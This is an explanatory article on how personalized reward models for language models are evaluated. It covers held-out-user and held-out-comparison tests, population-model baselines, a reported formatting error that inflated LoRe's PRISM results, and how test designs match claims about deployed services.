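In a test on held-out comparisons, PAL and LoRe would rank as equals, about 7 points ahead of the population model. On new users, PAL is 12 points behind LoRe and does worse than a model that ignores who is asking. Bose and colleagues also average the results for new users and users who supplied training data, and PAL beats the population model by 2.4 points on that average. The average describes a service in which half of all users supplied training data, and such services are rare.

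The same kind of reversal occurred with simulated users. On PersonalLLM, at the middle of three diversity settings, variational preference learning beat the population model by 6.1 points on known users but lost to it by 3.1 points on new ones.

Oddly, LoRe's gain is 3 points larger on new users than on known ones. Both groups supplied fewer than four comparisons per person on average, so new users' weights had no more evidence behind them than known users' weights, and only known users had shaped the shared functions. LoRe scored the same on both groups, and the larger gain comes entirely from the population model's lower score on new users.

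### A 36-point lead on new users

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger advantage for its method, which it describes as 1.7% more accurate than the previous best method on known users and 36% more accurate on new ones. Both figures are percentage points, whereas Cai and colleagues report relative improvements. Their 1.1% on new PRISM users is a difference of 0.7 points, and *PAL*'s 36% would be a relative improvement of 66%.

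The previous best method was P-DPO, a personalized form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Method | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, the same for everyone | 58.91% | 55.37% |
| P-DPO, individual version | 91.04% | 55.34% |
| P-DPO, cluster version | 91.12% | 54.55% |
| PAL | 92.82% | 91.63% |

P-DPO gained 32 points over ordinary DPO on known users and none on new ones. Whatever it used in place of a new user's learned representation carried no useful information about that user. PAL fitted its weights to ten comparisons from each new user. The 36 points are therefore the difference between a method that adapted and one whose score shows no sign of adaptation. They do not show how PAL would compare with P-DPO if both had learned from the same ten comparisons.

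The task also made adaptation easy. Chen and colleagues used a version of the Reddit data in which users choose summaries by length, with a majority preferring longer ones and a minority preferring shorter ones. If that rule has no exceptions, a single comparison is enough to tell which group a new user belongs to. PAL beat the other methods on new users with as few as two comparisons per user, and with 20 it was as accurate as on known users.

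When workers' real choices replace the length rule, PAL's gain over the population model is much smaller, and in some experiments it is negative. With 100 training comparisons per known worker, the gain on new Reddit workers was +4.9 points for Bose and colleagues, −1.9 for Cai and colleagues and −7.9 in *PerSPL*. The −7.9 is partly because the *PerSPL* experiments kept PAL's original language model, with 350 million parameters, while the population model used features from one with 8 billion.

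### Brackets around the rejected responses

In November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues described two errors in the software that Bose and colleagues had released with LoRe. One was the formatting error that had pushed accuracy on PRISM data to about 98%. The software stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, and it included the list's brackets and quotation marks in the language model's input. In 151 of 12,999 conversation turns, there was no rejected response, and the software gave the model an empty pair of brackets as the losing answer.

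A function that detects brackets can then predict nearly every choice without any information about preferences. All of LoRe's shared functions converged on that signal. LoRe's corrected accuracy was about 59%, no better than that of the pretrained reward model it builds on.

The other error was that the released code loaded that pretrained model without its final scoring layer and used a column of numbers from an internal layer instead. Bose and colleagues list the model's accuracy as a reference, and LoRe's training can also include a penalty that keeps the shared functions close to the model's scoring direction. The error may explain why the reference model scored 57.3% on new Reddit workers for Bose and colleagues but 62.6% for Cai and colleagues, although both cite the same family of pretrained models. A gain over an arbitrary internal column is weak evidence that a method works, so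 the population model is the safer baseline in the LoRe tables.

Eldagla and colleagues report that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the formatting error had affected the published accuracies. It is still unclear why the error would produce 71.0% rather than 98%. The population model in the published table read the same features and should have found the brackets just as easily, yet it scored 61% to 64%. LoRe's published accuracy on new users also rose as the support set grew, which could not happen if every shared function only detected brackets. LoRe's 71.0% is therefore unreliable, but the correction does not establish what the figure should have been. The PAL and variational preference learning rows are also in doubt, because those methods used the same features.

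### Why both tests missed the error

A held-out-comparisons test protects against memorized choices and a held-out-users test against memorized users, but neither protects against the brackets. The software added them for both known and new users while preparing the text, after people had made their choices.

Suppose both shared functions in the earlier example no longer measure brevity and warmth, and instead equal the same function f, which only detects the absence of brackets. Chloe's weights are w and 1 − w, so her score for any response is w·f + (1 − w)·f = f. The predictions stay the same whatever choices her support set contains. Ana and Ben get the same scores too. Accuracy is then equally high for known and new users, so the seen-unseen gap is zero.

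A seen-unseen gap of zero is therefore weak evidence that a method adapts well. The model could fit newcomers as well as it fits known users, or it could rely on something unrelated to the user. LoRe's 71.0% on both groups is compatible with either explanation.

A simple test would have revealed the brackets. Before the software prepares the text, the tester swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of the comparisons, then trains and scores the model as usual. There is no longer any preference to learn, so accuracy should be about 50%. But the faulty software would still put brackets around whichever response was labeled rejected, so accuracy would stay near 98%.

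The swap has to come before the text preparation. Eldagla and colleagues ran a similar control on their corrected data but flipped the labels after the language model had converted the text into numbers. Accuracy fell to 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment, which confirms that their fitting procedure does not create a signal from noise. But this control would have given about 50% even with the brackets in place, because late flips would have attached the brackets to winners and losers equally often.

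### A rerun of the same methods on PRISM

Cai and colleagues reran LoRe, PAL and several other methods on PRISM in 2026. Their results look very different.

| Method on PRISM | Known users | Gain | New users | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 64.3% | | 64.2% | |
| Group Preference Optimization | 64.2% | −0.1 | 64.2% | 0.0 |
| Variational preference learning | 64.6% | +0.3 | 64.0% | −0.2 |
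| PAL | 61.7% | −2.6 | 61.4% | −2.8 |
| LoRe | 63.0% | −1.3 | 63.1% | −1.1 |
| Written profiles (Ryan and colleagues), prompt only | 63.9% | −0.4 | 63.4% | −0.8 |
| Written profiles (Ryan and colleagues), fine-tuned | 64.3% | 0.0 | 64.5% | +0.3 |
| Cai and colleagues, same pretrained features | 64.8% | +0.5 | 64.9% | +0.7 |
| Cai and colleagues, newer pretrained features | 65.3% | +1.0 | 65.2% | +1.0 |

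LoRe's gain on new users fell from +10.0 points to −1.1. PAL's gap between seen and unseen users fell from 11.8 points to 0.3, so its apparent overfitting to seen users disappeared along with its gain. Among the older personalized methods, the largest gain on seen or unseen users was 0.3 points, and accuracies typically varied by about 1 point across different splits of the users. Cai and colleagues conclude that existing methods struggle to extract user-specific signals from so little data.

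Their own method did better, but the 1.0-point gain in the last row is measured against a model with different features. That version uses features from a newer pretrained reward model, which by itself scores 0.6 points higher on new PRISM users than the older one. With the same features as the population model, the gain on new users is 0.7 points. Cai and colleagues mark only the version with newer features as significantly better than the best baseline.

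The rerun also has some independent support. After correcting the software, Eldagla and colleagues found that the pretrained model scored 59.0% on held-out PRISM comparisons and that the shared part of their own model scored 63.3%. The rerun gave 59.5% for the pretrained model and 64.3% for the population model on known users. The results agree to within about one percentage point, even though the two groups used different data splits. This agreement covers only known users, because Eldagla and colleagues did not score new PRISM users in that experiment.

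### Other papers that ran LoRe

An error in released software can spread to research that builds on it. *PerSPL* states that its LoRe baseline comes from LoRe's official code, but its four benchmarks do not include PRISM, the dataset whose features Eldagla and colleagues had to extract again because of the formatting error.

Cai and colleagues use the same datasets as Bose and colleagues and also divide the users into two equal groups, but they may not have run the same software. Their accuracies are evidence that their text did not contain the brackets. A population model trained on text with brackets would have learned to detect them, and theirs scored only 64%.

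Lee and colleagues also use LoRe as a baseline on PRISM, but with a different language model, Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned in full. Changing the model does not by itself remove a formatting error, so it is worth checking the prepared text before relying on their PRISM figures.

### A weak population model makes every gain larger

LoRe's gain varies a great deal on other datasets too, where nobody has reported a formatting error.

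| Data | Experiment by | Gain on known users | Gain on new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, least diverse setting | Bose and colleagues | +2.8 | +3.0 |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse setting | *PerSPL* | +5.8 | +5.0 |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 comparisons per known worker | Bose and colleagues | +5.0 | +6.2 |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 comparisons per known worker | Cai and colleagues | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 comparisons per known worker | *PerSPL* | +2.1 | +4.1 |
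| Chatbot Arena | *PerSPL* | +1.0 | +0.3 |

For the simulated users of PersonalLLM, both experiments found a clear gain. For Reddit workers, the gain on new users ranges from 0.8 to 6.2 points, mostly because the population model's score differs between the experiments. LoRe scored nearly the same on new workers in both, with 68.6% in the experiment by Cai and colleagues and 68.4% in *PerSPL*. The population model scored 67.8% for Cai and colleagues but 64.3% in *PerSPL*, so LoRe's gain there was five times as large.

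The population model in *PerSPL* also shows signs of poor training. Its accuracy on new Reddit workers had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across five runs, compared with 0.4 for LoRe. On average it scored slightly below the frozen pretrained model, which uses the same features but was not trained on the Reddit choices in that experiment.

The results on HelpSteer2 are more extreme. In the more diverse of the two settings in *PerSPL*, the population model scored 53.0% on new simulated users, close to guessing, while the frozen pretrained model scored 62.6%. LoRe scored 64.8%, a gain of 11.8 points over the population model and 2.2 over the frozen one. Pooled training is difficult when users disagree this much, but the population model had the same features as the frozen model and could in principle have reproduced its scores. With a well-tuned penalty on departures from the pretrained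 scores, it should not have fallen almost 10 points below the frozen model.

A tester can guard against this by including both non-personalized models and computing the gain from whichever is more accurate.

### Subtracting the gap of a frozen model

The choice of baseline also matters when a method does worse on new users than on known ones. The usual explanation is overfitting to the people in the training data, but new users may simply be harder to predict. Comparing a frozen model's performance on the two groups can show how much harder they are.

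Each of the five *PerSPL* runs on Chatbot Arena randomly divides the same 38 people into a known group and a new group. One baseline, the pretrained reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, received no further training. It scored 80.33% on the known group and 76.89% on the new group, a gap of 3.44 points. The model could not have overfit to the known group, because its training ended before the 38 people were divided. Even if its training data included some of their votes, the random assignment would not have favored either group.

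The gap is due to chance in how people were assigned to the two groups. All 38 people and their test comparisons stay the same in every run, so the frozen model's average over the two groups is always 78.61%, and if it scores above that on the known group, it scores equally far below it on the new one. In a typical run, each group's accuracy was about 2.2 points from that average, which gives the mean over five runs a standard error of about 1 point. The actual imbalance was 1.7 points, which is somewhat unlucky but not suspicious. Twenty runs would have halved the standard error.

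Since every method faced the same divisions, the tester can subtract the frozen model's gap:

corrected gap = (method's accuracy on known users − method's accuracy on new users) − (frozen model's accuracy on known users − frozen model's accuracy on new users)

| Method on Chatbot Arena | Known users | New users | Raw gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen pretrained model | 80.33% | 76.89% | 3.44 | 0 |
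| Population model | 80.25% | 78.12% | 2.13 | −1.31 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 79.44% | 77.68% | 1.76 | −1.68 |
| LoRe | 81.27% | 78.38% | 2.89 | −0.55 |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 80.69% | 77.17% | 3.52 | +0.08 |
| *PerSPL* | 82.99% | 81.04% | 1.95 | −1.49 |

The method of Cai and colleagues scores 3.5 points lower on new users than on known users, but the frozen model also scores 3.4 points lower on them. The difference between these two drops, the corrected gap, is 0.08 points, which is far too small to interpret. None of the other methods has a positive corrected gap, so these results contain no evidence of overfitting to known users.

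The corrected gap also equals the method's gain over the frozen model on known users minus its gain on new users. LoRe gained 0.94 points on known users and 1.49 on new users, so its corrected gap is −0.55.

A negative corrected gap does not mean that a method serves new users better than known users. The new users started with lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve. The known users also supplied about twice as many comparisons each, and subtracting the frozen model's gap does not correct for that difference.

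The frozen model must also be the one the method builds on. Subtracting the frozen model's score would not be meaningful for PAL and variational preference learning, because *PerSPL* ran them on smaller language models and scored them on pooled comparisons. PAL shows again that a small gap between known and new users can mean little, since it scored 58.40% on known users and 58.36% on new ones, far below the frozen model on both.

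A frozen model's gap can also reveal a problem with the experiment, because the gap should shrink toward zero over many random divisions. In the 20 divisions of PRISM by Cai and colleagues, the older pretrained model scored 59.5% on both groups. In the 20 divisions by Bose and colleagues, the reference model scored 58.8% on known users and 57.3% on new ones. Its accuracy on each group varied by a little over 1 point between divisions, so the average difference would have a standard error of only about 0.5 points even if the two groups' scores had always moved in opposite directions. The 1.5-point gap is three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A reader could have noticed this in the published table in April 2025, well before anyone found the brackets.

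Dividing people into known and new groups several times allows a more direct comparison that does not need a frozen model. Most people will be in each group at least once, and in the Chatbot Arena experiment their test comparisons stay the same. The tester can take the difference between each person's accuracy when known and when new, then average the differences over people. Because this compares each person with themselves, it does not matter whether one group happened to be harder to predict. With five random divisions into halves, each person has a 1 in 16 chance of always being in the same group, which would exclude two or three of the 38 people. With 20 divisions, the chance is about 1 in 500,000.

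## Separating adaptation to a user from a better shared model

Many papers compare a personalized model with the frozen pretrained reward model it builds on. The personalized model can do better on both known and new users without learning anything about any individual, because training also adjusts the shared parameters, which may become better at predicting what most people in the dataset like.

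### Two gains that add up

The total gain over the starting model is the adaptation gain, which is the personalized model's lead over the population model, plus a shared gain:

total gain = shared gain + adaptation gain

shared gain = accuracy of the population model − accuracy of the starting model

In each test, the tester scores the same comparisons with all three models. The tester trains the population model on the known users' training comparisons with the names removed, using the same features and loss as the personalized model.

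Testing on new users requires one more control, because the personalized model receives support comparisons from those users and the population model doesn't. If the new users come from another country, for example, fitting each person's weights may only capture what people in that country have in common. With sixty new users and five support comparisons each, the tester can fit one set of weights to all 300 comparisons and use it for everyone. Any gain from separate weights over this shared set is adaptation to individuals.

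The table splits some published gains on new users into two parts. The accuracies come from the papers, and each part is a difference between two accuracies, in percentage points.

| Data | Experiment by | Starting model | Population model | Personalized model | Shared gain | Adaptation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 59.5% | 64.2% | 64.9% | +4.7 | +0.7 |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 54.9% | 60.2% | 61.6% | +5.3 | +1.4 |
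| Reddit TLDR | Lee and colleagues | 51.8% | 60.4% | 62.4% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | Lee and colleagues | 58.9% | 90.5% | 95.1% | +31.6 | +4.6 |
| Reddit TLDR | *PerSPL* | 64.6% | 64.3% | 70.1% | −0.3 | +5.8 |

In both PRISM experiments, about 80% or more of the total gain came from a better shared model. Even in the PersonalLLM setting where simulated users differ most, a shared model accounted for 31.6 of the 36.2 points gained.

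In the last row, the poorly trained population model in *PerSPL* distorts the split between adaptation and a better shared model, because the whole 5.8-point improvement counts as adaptation. Cai and colleagues' population model gained 5.2 points on new Reddit workers. If the population model in *PerSPL* had accounted for half of the 5.8 points, the adaptation gain would have been 2.9 points.

### A population term and a personal term

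Most weighted-sum models mix common and individual tastes in one list of weights per user. If Ana's weight on brevity is 1, the number alone does not indicate how much of it reflects a liking for brevity that everyone shares. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, writes the weights as a sum:

weights of user u = population term + personal term of user u

In the earlier example, Ana's weights for brevity and warmth are 1 and 0.2, and Ben's are −0.5 and 1. If the population term is their average, 0.25 and 0.6, Ana's personal term is 0.75 and −0.4, and Ben's is −0.75 and 0.4. Setting both personal terms to zero leaves a population model that scores every response the same way for both users. In the comparison where response A has brevity 2 and response B has warmth 1, this model scores B higher by 0.1. That prediction is right for Ben and wrong for Ana, so accuracy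 falls from 100% to 50%, and the adaptation gain is the difference of 50 percentage points.

Eldagla and colleagues fit the shared functions, the population term and all the personal terms together. They add two terms to the average Bradley-Terry penalty:

0.01 · (size of the population part)² + 10 · average over users of (size of the personal part)²

Combining a set of weights with the shared functions gives a vector of 4,096 coefficients, and the size of a part is the norm of that vector. The researchers chose the factors 0.01 and 10 using validation comparisons.

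The penalty factor is 10 on the personal terms and 0.01 on the population term, which pushes whatever users have in common into the population term. Moving the same amount from every personal term to the population term leaves all predictions unchanged, so at the minimum of the training loss, no such move can reduce the sum of the two penalties. This requires 0.01 times the population term to equal 10 times the average personal term. The average personal term is then a thousandth of the population term, so deleting the personal terms removes almost nothing that users share.

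The same deletion does not work for Bose and colleagues' method, because its weights must add up to 1. The tester can instead give everyone the average weights or train a population model separately. Separate training is a useful check for any method, because the shared functions in a jointly trained model were also trained to work with the personal terms.

### Deleting the personal terms of known users

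On Community Alignment, the full model beat its starting model by about 3.0 points on known users. Deleting every personal term changed accuracy by only 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs, so essentially all of the gain came from the shared part of the model. The direction of that small change is unclear because Eldagla and colleagues attach a minus sign to both the effect of the deletion and the contribution of the terms.

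The researchers then looked for conditions under which the personal terms might help:

- They varied the factor on the personal terms over nine values from 0 to 16, in case a strong penalty was suppressing them. The terms made no difference beyond noise at any value, even with the penalty removed.
- They restricted the test to people with the most data, 141 annotators with at least 200 comparisons and 37 with at least 250. Neither group gained from personalization.
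- They scored each person's held-out comparisons with the weights of a randomly chosen other person. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, people's own weights were about as accurate as a stranger's.

Swapping weights between users is a useful control because the features, loss and number of parameters stay the same. It can't replace a comparison with the population model, though. Ana's weights might predict her comparisons better than Ben's weights do but worse than the population model does, if they were estimated from too little data.

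Similar evidence comes from a related task, predicting how a particular annotator will label a text. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that models were more accurate for annotators who agreed with others, but found no statistically significant positive association between a model's accuracy for an annotator and the number of training labels that annotator supplied. If the models had learned individual tastes, more data from a person should usually have helped. The evidence is only correlational, and people who label more may also be harder to predict.

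### New users with 5 to 50 comparisons

Eldagla and colleagues trained on 140 Community Alignment annotators and tested on 60 others. They froze the shared functions and the population term, then fitted only a personal term to each new user's support set. On the new users, the starting model scored 63.76%. Adding only the population term raised the score to 66.64%, a gain of 2.88 points without any personal term.

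| Support comparisons per new user | Adapted model | Total gain | Adaptation gain, with standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.40% | +1.64 | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | 65.50% | +1.74 | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
| 25 | 66.30% | +2.54 | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| 50 | 66.11% | +2.35 | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

With five comparisons per person, the adapted model was 1.6 points more accurate than the starting model on new users. The better shared model raised accuracy by 2.8 points, and adaptation then lowered it by 1.2, a loss that comparing only the adapted and starting models would hide.

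The adaptation curve would also wrongly suggest that the model is gradually learning about each person. The model is most accurate with no support comparisons at all. Accuracy rises from 65.4% to about 66% along the curve because a larger support set lowers accuracy less than a smaller one does.

These are averages over three runs, and the spreads are about as large as most of the losses, so the evidence that adaptation did not help is stronger than the evidence that it hurt.

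Eldagla and colleagues attribute the losses at small support sizes to fitting noise. Their objective may also contribute, because it averages the Bradley-Terry penalty over comparisons. This gives the regularization on the personal term the same relative strength whether a person supplied 5 comparisons or 50. The usual statistical treatment sums the penalties instead, so the pull toward the population term is relatively ten times stronger with 5 comparisons than with 50. If the researchers used the averaged objective for new users, the model fit the smallest support sets too closely. A tester can avoid this by using validation users to choose the regularization strength separately for each support size.

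### Planting preferences that are known to exist

When a method shows no gain, there may be no individual preferences to find, or the method may be unable to find them. In a positive control, researchers add individual preferences to the data and check whether the method recovers them, which helps separate these explanations. Eldagla and colleagues ran two positive controls.

The first used 60 simulated users, who prefer different mixtures of ten qualities. For 37% of the distinct response pairs, some users preferred one response and others preferred the other. On one split, the starting model scored 48.0%, a single direction fitted to all users scored 52.2%, and users' own directions scored 91.1%. The shared gain was therefore 4 points and the adaptation gain was 39. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction scored 40 points higher than another user's.

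Despite its high accuracy, the method often failed to identify a user's tastes. The fitted direction was closer to the user's own true direction than to anyone else's for only about half of the simulated users.

The second control kept PRISM's real responses but changed their numerical representations. For each comparison, the researchers took the difference between the two responses' representations and replaced its component along a chosen direction with an artificial one. Half of the simulated preferences favored that direction and half opposed it, so two groups of users had opposite tastes. Each user supplied 15 comparisons.

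With no planted preference, personal directions scored 54.2% and a direction shared by all users scored 57.3%. When the planted component was half as long as a typical difference between two responses, personal directions scored 87.7%, while the shared direction stayed at 57.3%. The results were similar whether the planted direction was random or represented confidence or fluency.

These controls show that the code works well enough to find some individual preferences from only 15 comparisons per person, but not that it would find weak ones. If the length of a 4,096-number difference were spread evenly over all directions, the component along any one direction would typically be 1/64 of the total. The weakest planted preference was half of the total, about 32 times as much. The planted preference also concerned the same quality in every user, who was either for or against it, whereas real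 differences may be spread over many qualities.

A more informative control would plant progressively weaker preferences until the adaptation gain disappears. The tester could then report that individual preferences above a certain strength would have shown up.

### What the absence of a gain leaves open

Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from two datasets and one pretrained reward model. Three features of the experiments could hide real individual preferences.

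The first is the representation, because the method can only reweight the 4,096 numbers that the pretrained model computes for a response. That model's developers trained it to predict pooled preferences, so it may discard qualities on which people disagree. Barreto and colleagues similarly found that, with simulated users, refitting the last layer of a population model gave almost no adaptation gain, while learning new shared functions gave 8 points. The strong penalty on personal terms may add to the problem, because it leaves little benefit in having the shared functions capture qualities that only some people like.

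The second is the choice of responses. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models answer too much alike for people's choices to reveal their values. A person can't show a preference for a religious answer, for example, if every answer offered is secular. They examined 21 models on everyday prompts, using two dimensions from international surveys of values. In 60% to 80% of cases, four responses drawn from a model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasized security and survival. Standard training methods failed to learn preferences along these dimensions from PRISM's responses.

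This argument is weaker for Community Alignment, because Zhang and colleagues built it to avoid the problem. They had a model write four responses at once that represent diverse values. Choices between these responses should reveal more about each person, yet the personal terms did not help there either. However, Eldagla and colleagues used only the English-language data, which probably excludes much of the variation between the five countries.

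The third is how much people disagree. Dong and colleagues define the "room for personalization" as the gap between a population model's accuracy and the rate at which people agree with their own earlier choices, which they estimate is at most about 90%. On Reddit TLDR, where the majority's choice matches individual labelers 81% to 87% of the time, a perfect population model would leave at most 3 to 9 points for personalization.

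In the experiments in the table above, population models scored 60% to 64% on new Reddit workers, so a better shared model could still raise accuracy toward 81%. A new method can therefore improve accuracy by many points on such data without learning any individual differences. The tester needs a strong population model to tell whether an improvement comes from adapting to users or from a better shared model.

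### Experiments in which personalization helped

Several experiments report positive adaptation gains. How much they show depends on whether the population model had the same training as the personalized one.

Lee and colleagues gained 2.1 points over the population model on known PRISM users and 1.4 on new ones, but they also changed the training loss. Their loss divides the predicted lead of one response over the other by √(1 + πv/8), where v measures how much the shared functions disagree about the lead. If two equally weighted functions give leads of 2 and −1, the average is 0.5 and v is 2.25, so the loss uses a lead of 0.36. The division never reverses a lead, so it affects what the model learns but not which response it picks from given scores.

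When Lee and colleagues replaced this loss with the ordinary one, their personalized model fell to 58.3% on known PRISM users and 58.1% on new ones, about 2 points below the population model, which also used the ordinary loss. The gain on PRISM therefore depended on the new loss, which the population model never used. On PersonalLLM, the personalized model still led by 2 points or more with the ordinary loss, which is better evidence of adaptation, though only to simulated users. The table of ablations, which are versions of the model with one component removed, lacks a control with several shared functions, the new loss, and the same weights for everyone.

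Cai and colleagues' method gained 0.7 points on new PRISM users, partly because its training gives extra weight to hard-to-predict users. Without that weighting, the method scored 64.5% instead of 64.9%, which reduces the gain to 0.3 points. A population model could use the same weighting.

The single adaptation step on PRISM, about 0.001 per weight, may also have changed very little. If the learned weights are around 0.5, a step that small can reverse a prediction only when the two functions almost cancel out. Scoring new users with the learned starting weights, before any adaptation, would show how much of the remaining gain comes from the support set.

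On Chatbot Arena, *PerSPL* beat the population model by 2.9 points on new users, the largest gain on new users in these experiments for real people choosing between chatbot answers. But its training also used unlabeled responses, which the population model did not receive. The test included only 38 people, and the population model's accuracy varied by 3 points across runs.

Dong and colleagues used the same base model for both approaches, fine-tuning one copy on everyone's choices and a separate copy for each user. The two approaches performed about equally well on Reddit TLDR, but separate models did much better on PersonalLLM and on P-SOUPS, a dataset whose six simulated users disagree on almost every comparison. Personal models can therefore produce large gains when users disagree strongly and supply plenty of consistent data, as they did by design in the simulations.

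*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists each model's change after adaptation next to its score, which shows whether adaptation helped that model. The experiment used five simulated PersonalLLM users with 50 examples each. The paper's own model, which combines a few specialized scoring functions, improved the most. Two other models of this kind got worse after adaptation, even though simulated users never contradict themselves. A single reward model already averaged 92.4% over the five users, so there was little room for personalization.

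### Personalized and pooled training judged by the same people

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, measured both gains with human judges. They tested language models that write answers rather than reward models, but the split works in the same way. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants returned and talked with four anonymous models:

- an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as released, which served as the starting model;
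- the same model fine-tuned on all participants' PRISM preferences pooled together;
- the same model fine-tuned on the same preferences with P-DPO, which learns a separate representation for each participant;
- a Llama model given a written description of the participant.

Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100. The pooled model scored 4.33 points above the starting model, which is the shared gain. The personalized model scored 5.78 points above the starting model, so adaptation added about 1.5 points, a quarter of the total gain. The model with a written description scored 3.61 points below the starting model, largely because its answers were shorter.

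The adaptation gain was statistically significant for the ratings, but other measures gave weaker results. Participants chose the personalized model's first answer 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%, a difference just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. When participants ranked the models after full conversations, the two did not differ significantly.

Part of the shared gain came from longer answers. Both fine-tuned models wrote longer answers than the starting model, and participants tended to prefer them. Adjusting for length weakened the pooled model's advantage more than the personalized model's, which suggests that personalization did more than make answers longer.

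The two fine-tuned models were trained slightly differently, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the personal representations. P-DPO also learns a generic user representation for people absent from training. Giving that representation to every participant would have isolated the effect, much as deleting the personal terms does in Reward Basis Decomposition. All 530 participants had supplied training data, so the experiment tested known users and did not measure the adaptation gain for new ones.

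Kirk and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4o simulate each participant. When GPT-4o ranked the participants' real conversations, it correctly placed both fine-tuned models above the starting model but wrongly placed the pooled model above the personalized one. It picked the participant's favorite 40% of the time, compared with 69% for predictions from the participant's own ratings. Simulated judges can therefore detect a large shared gain and still mistake a small gain from adapting to each user for a loss.

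## Matching a test result to a claim about deployment

A test supports a claim about a service only if the users, the data the model has about them and the scored comparisons resemble those in the service. The table lists a suitable test for each of five common claims.

| Claim: the model better predicts the choices of | Users in the test | What the model may learn from | What the tester scores |
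|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers with a history | Known users | Their comparisons up to a cutoff date | Their later comparisons |
| A newcomer after ten comparisons | New users | Each person's first ten comparisons | Their later comparisons |
| A newcomer at the first message | New users | Nothing, or only answers given at sign-up | Their first comparisons |
| People from a country absent from training | New users from a country that the tester left out | As many comparisons as newcomers will supply | Their later comparisons |
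| The same person six months later | Known or new users | Comparisons up to a cutoff date | Comparisons made six months after it |

### Existing customers

A held-out-comparisons test covers only the people who supplied the training data, and they may be only some of the existing customers. If the developer trained the model in January and Chloe joined in February, the shared parameters were trained without her data, even if she has made 60 comparisons by June. The relevant result for her comes from a held-out-users test with 60 support comparisons.

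Neither test covers customers with too little history to pass the filters.

### Newcomers after a stated number of comparisons

A held-out-users test supports a claim about new users only at the support size it used. The evidence is stronger when the support sets hold each person's first comparisons. A held-out-comparisons result shows at most that the model can represent tastes like those of the training users when it has plenty of data about each user.

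An adaptation curve scores the same people at every support size. Comparing people with short histories to people with long ones is not a substitute. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested a system that has a language model write 64 responses and then picks one. It measured quality with ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap with the text the person really wrote. Between people with 25 to 49 past articles and those with 100 or more, the score rose from 0.369 to 0.410 for titles of scholarly articles but fell from 0.195 to 0.139 for news headlines. The system put only three retrieved items from each history into the prompt, however long the history was, so these differences may reflect who the people are as much as how much data they supplied.

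"Cold start" can also refer to a different kind of test. In their *P-GenRM* experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave reward models sparse user histories and had them rank answers from six language models. They compared each ranking with one based on three other models' scores. Their method's average correlation was 0.638, against 0.619 for a much larger language model. Every correlation they list is a value that a single ranking of six items can produce, so each of the three subject areas may have contributed only one ranking. If so, swapping two neighboring models in one area would change the average by as much as the 0.019 lead. The lead is weak evidence about how well the method predicts a new user's choices.

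### Newcomers at the first message

Of the two tests, only a held-out-users test with an empty support set gives information about a user's first message. Everyone in a held-out-comparisons test already has a history. When the support set is empty, the personalized model can beat the population model only if its default weights are better for people in general.

A service can still personalize the first response if it asks people about themselves when they join. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, a language model, different kinds of information about PRISM participants and had it predict their choices. On 15% of the data, it was right 62.4% of the time without any user information. Adding a participant's self-description raised this to 63.2%, demographic details to 63.3%, and the participant's own instructions for how an AI should behave to 64.2%. These are averages over five runs, reported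 without intervals, so the order of the three is uncertain.

### People from an absent country or group

Neither standard test supports this claim when the tester divides people at random. It takes a held-out-users test that leaves out the whole country.

Reporting accuracy for each group in a random split doesn't show how well a model would serve a group missing from its training data. Zhang and colleagues grouped PRISM users by their inferred preferences and found accuracies from 58.1% to 75.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points across groups. The median group had 105 scored samples. If the model were right 65% of the time for everyone, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.7 points in groups of that size. The figures therefore give no clear sign that the model serves some of these groups worse than others.

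### The same person months later

Most tests on held-out users or held-out comparisons use comparisons from the same period as the training or support data. Chronological splits help, but they support a claim only for the length of time between the earlier data and the test comparisons.

How much a delay matters seems to depend on what people are asked. Kirk and colleagues showed 530 returning PRISM participants their own descriptions, written about 22 months earlier, of how an AI should behave. Of these, 488 (92%) agreed that the description still represented their preferences. People may find it easier to endorse their own words than to revise them, and participants who returned may differ from those who didn't.

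Specific choices were less stable in *DRACULA* (2026), a study of which actions people want an AI research agent to carry out. Users made their selections again after five months. The F1 score between the two sets, which is 1 when they match exactly, was 0.672 overall and ranged from 0.434 to 0.945 for individual users. GPT-5, given each user's history, predicted the original selections about as well as the users' later selections did, with a score of 0.664.

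Life events can also change what people want. *HorizonBench* (2026) reports a 13-week study in which 160 people rated six related preferences before a planned life event and again two weeks after it. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of those preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

A tester can measure how time affects a reward model by freezing it at a cutoff date and computing the adaptation gain one, three and six months later. If accuracy falls equally for the personalized model and the population model, the likely cause is new kinds of prompts or responses. If only the adaptation gain shrinks, the user parameters are probably out of date, and refitting them to recent comparisons should restore some of the gain.

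### Averages over known and new users

Bose and colleagues also report an "overall" accuracy, in which the two tests count equally. An overall accuracy of 89% could come from 94% on known users and 84% on new ones, or from 89% on both, so it doesn't support any of the five claims. It describes the average user of a service only if its weights match the service's own mix:

expected accuracy = (share of known users × accuracy on known users) + (share of new users × accuracy on new users)

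In the PersonalLLM experiment with moderately diverse users, variational preference learning scored 93.9% on known users and 84.1% on new ones. The population model scored 87.8% and 87.2%.

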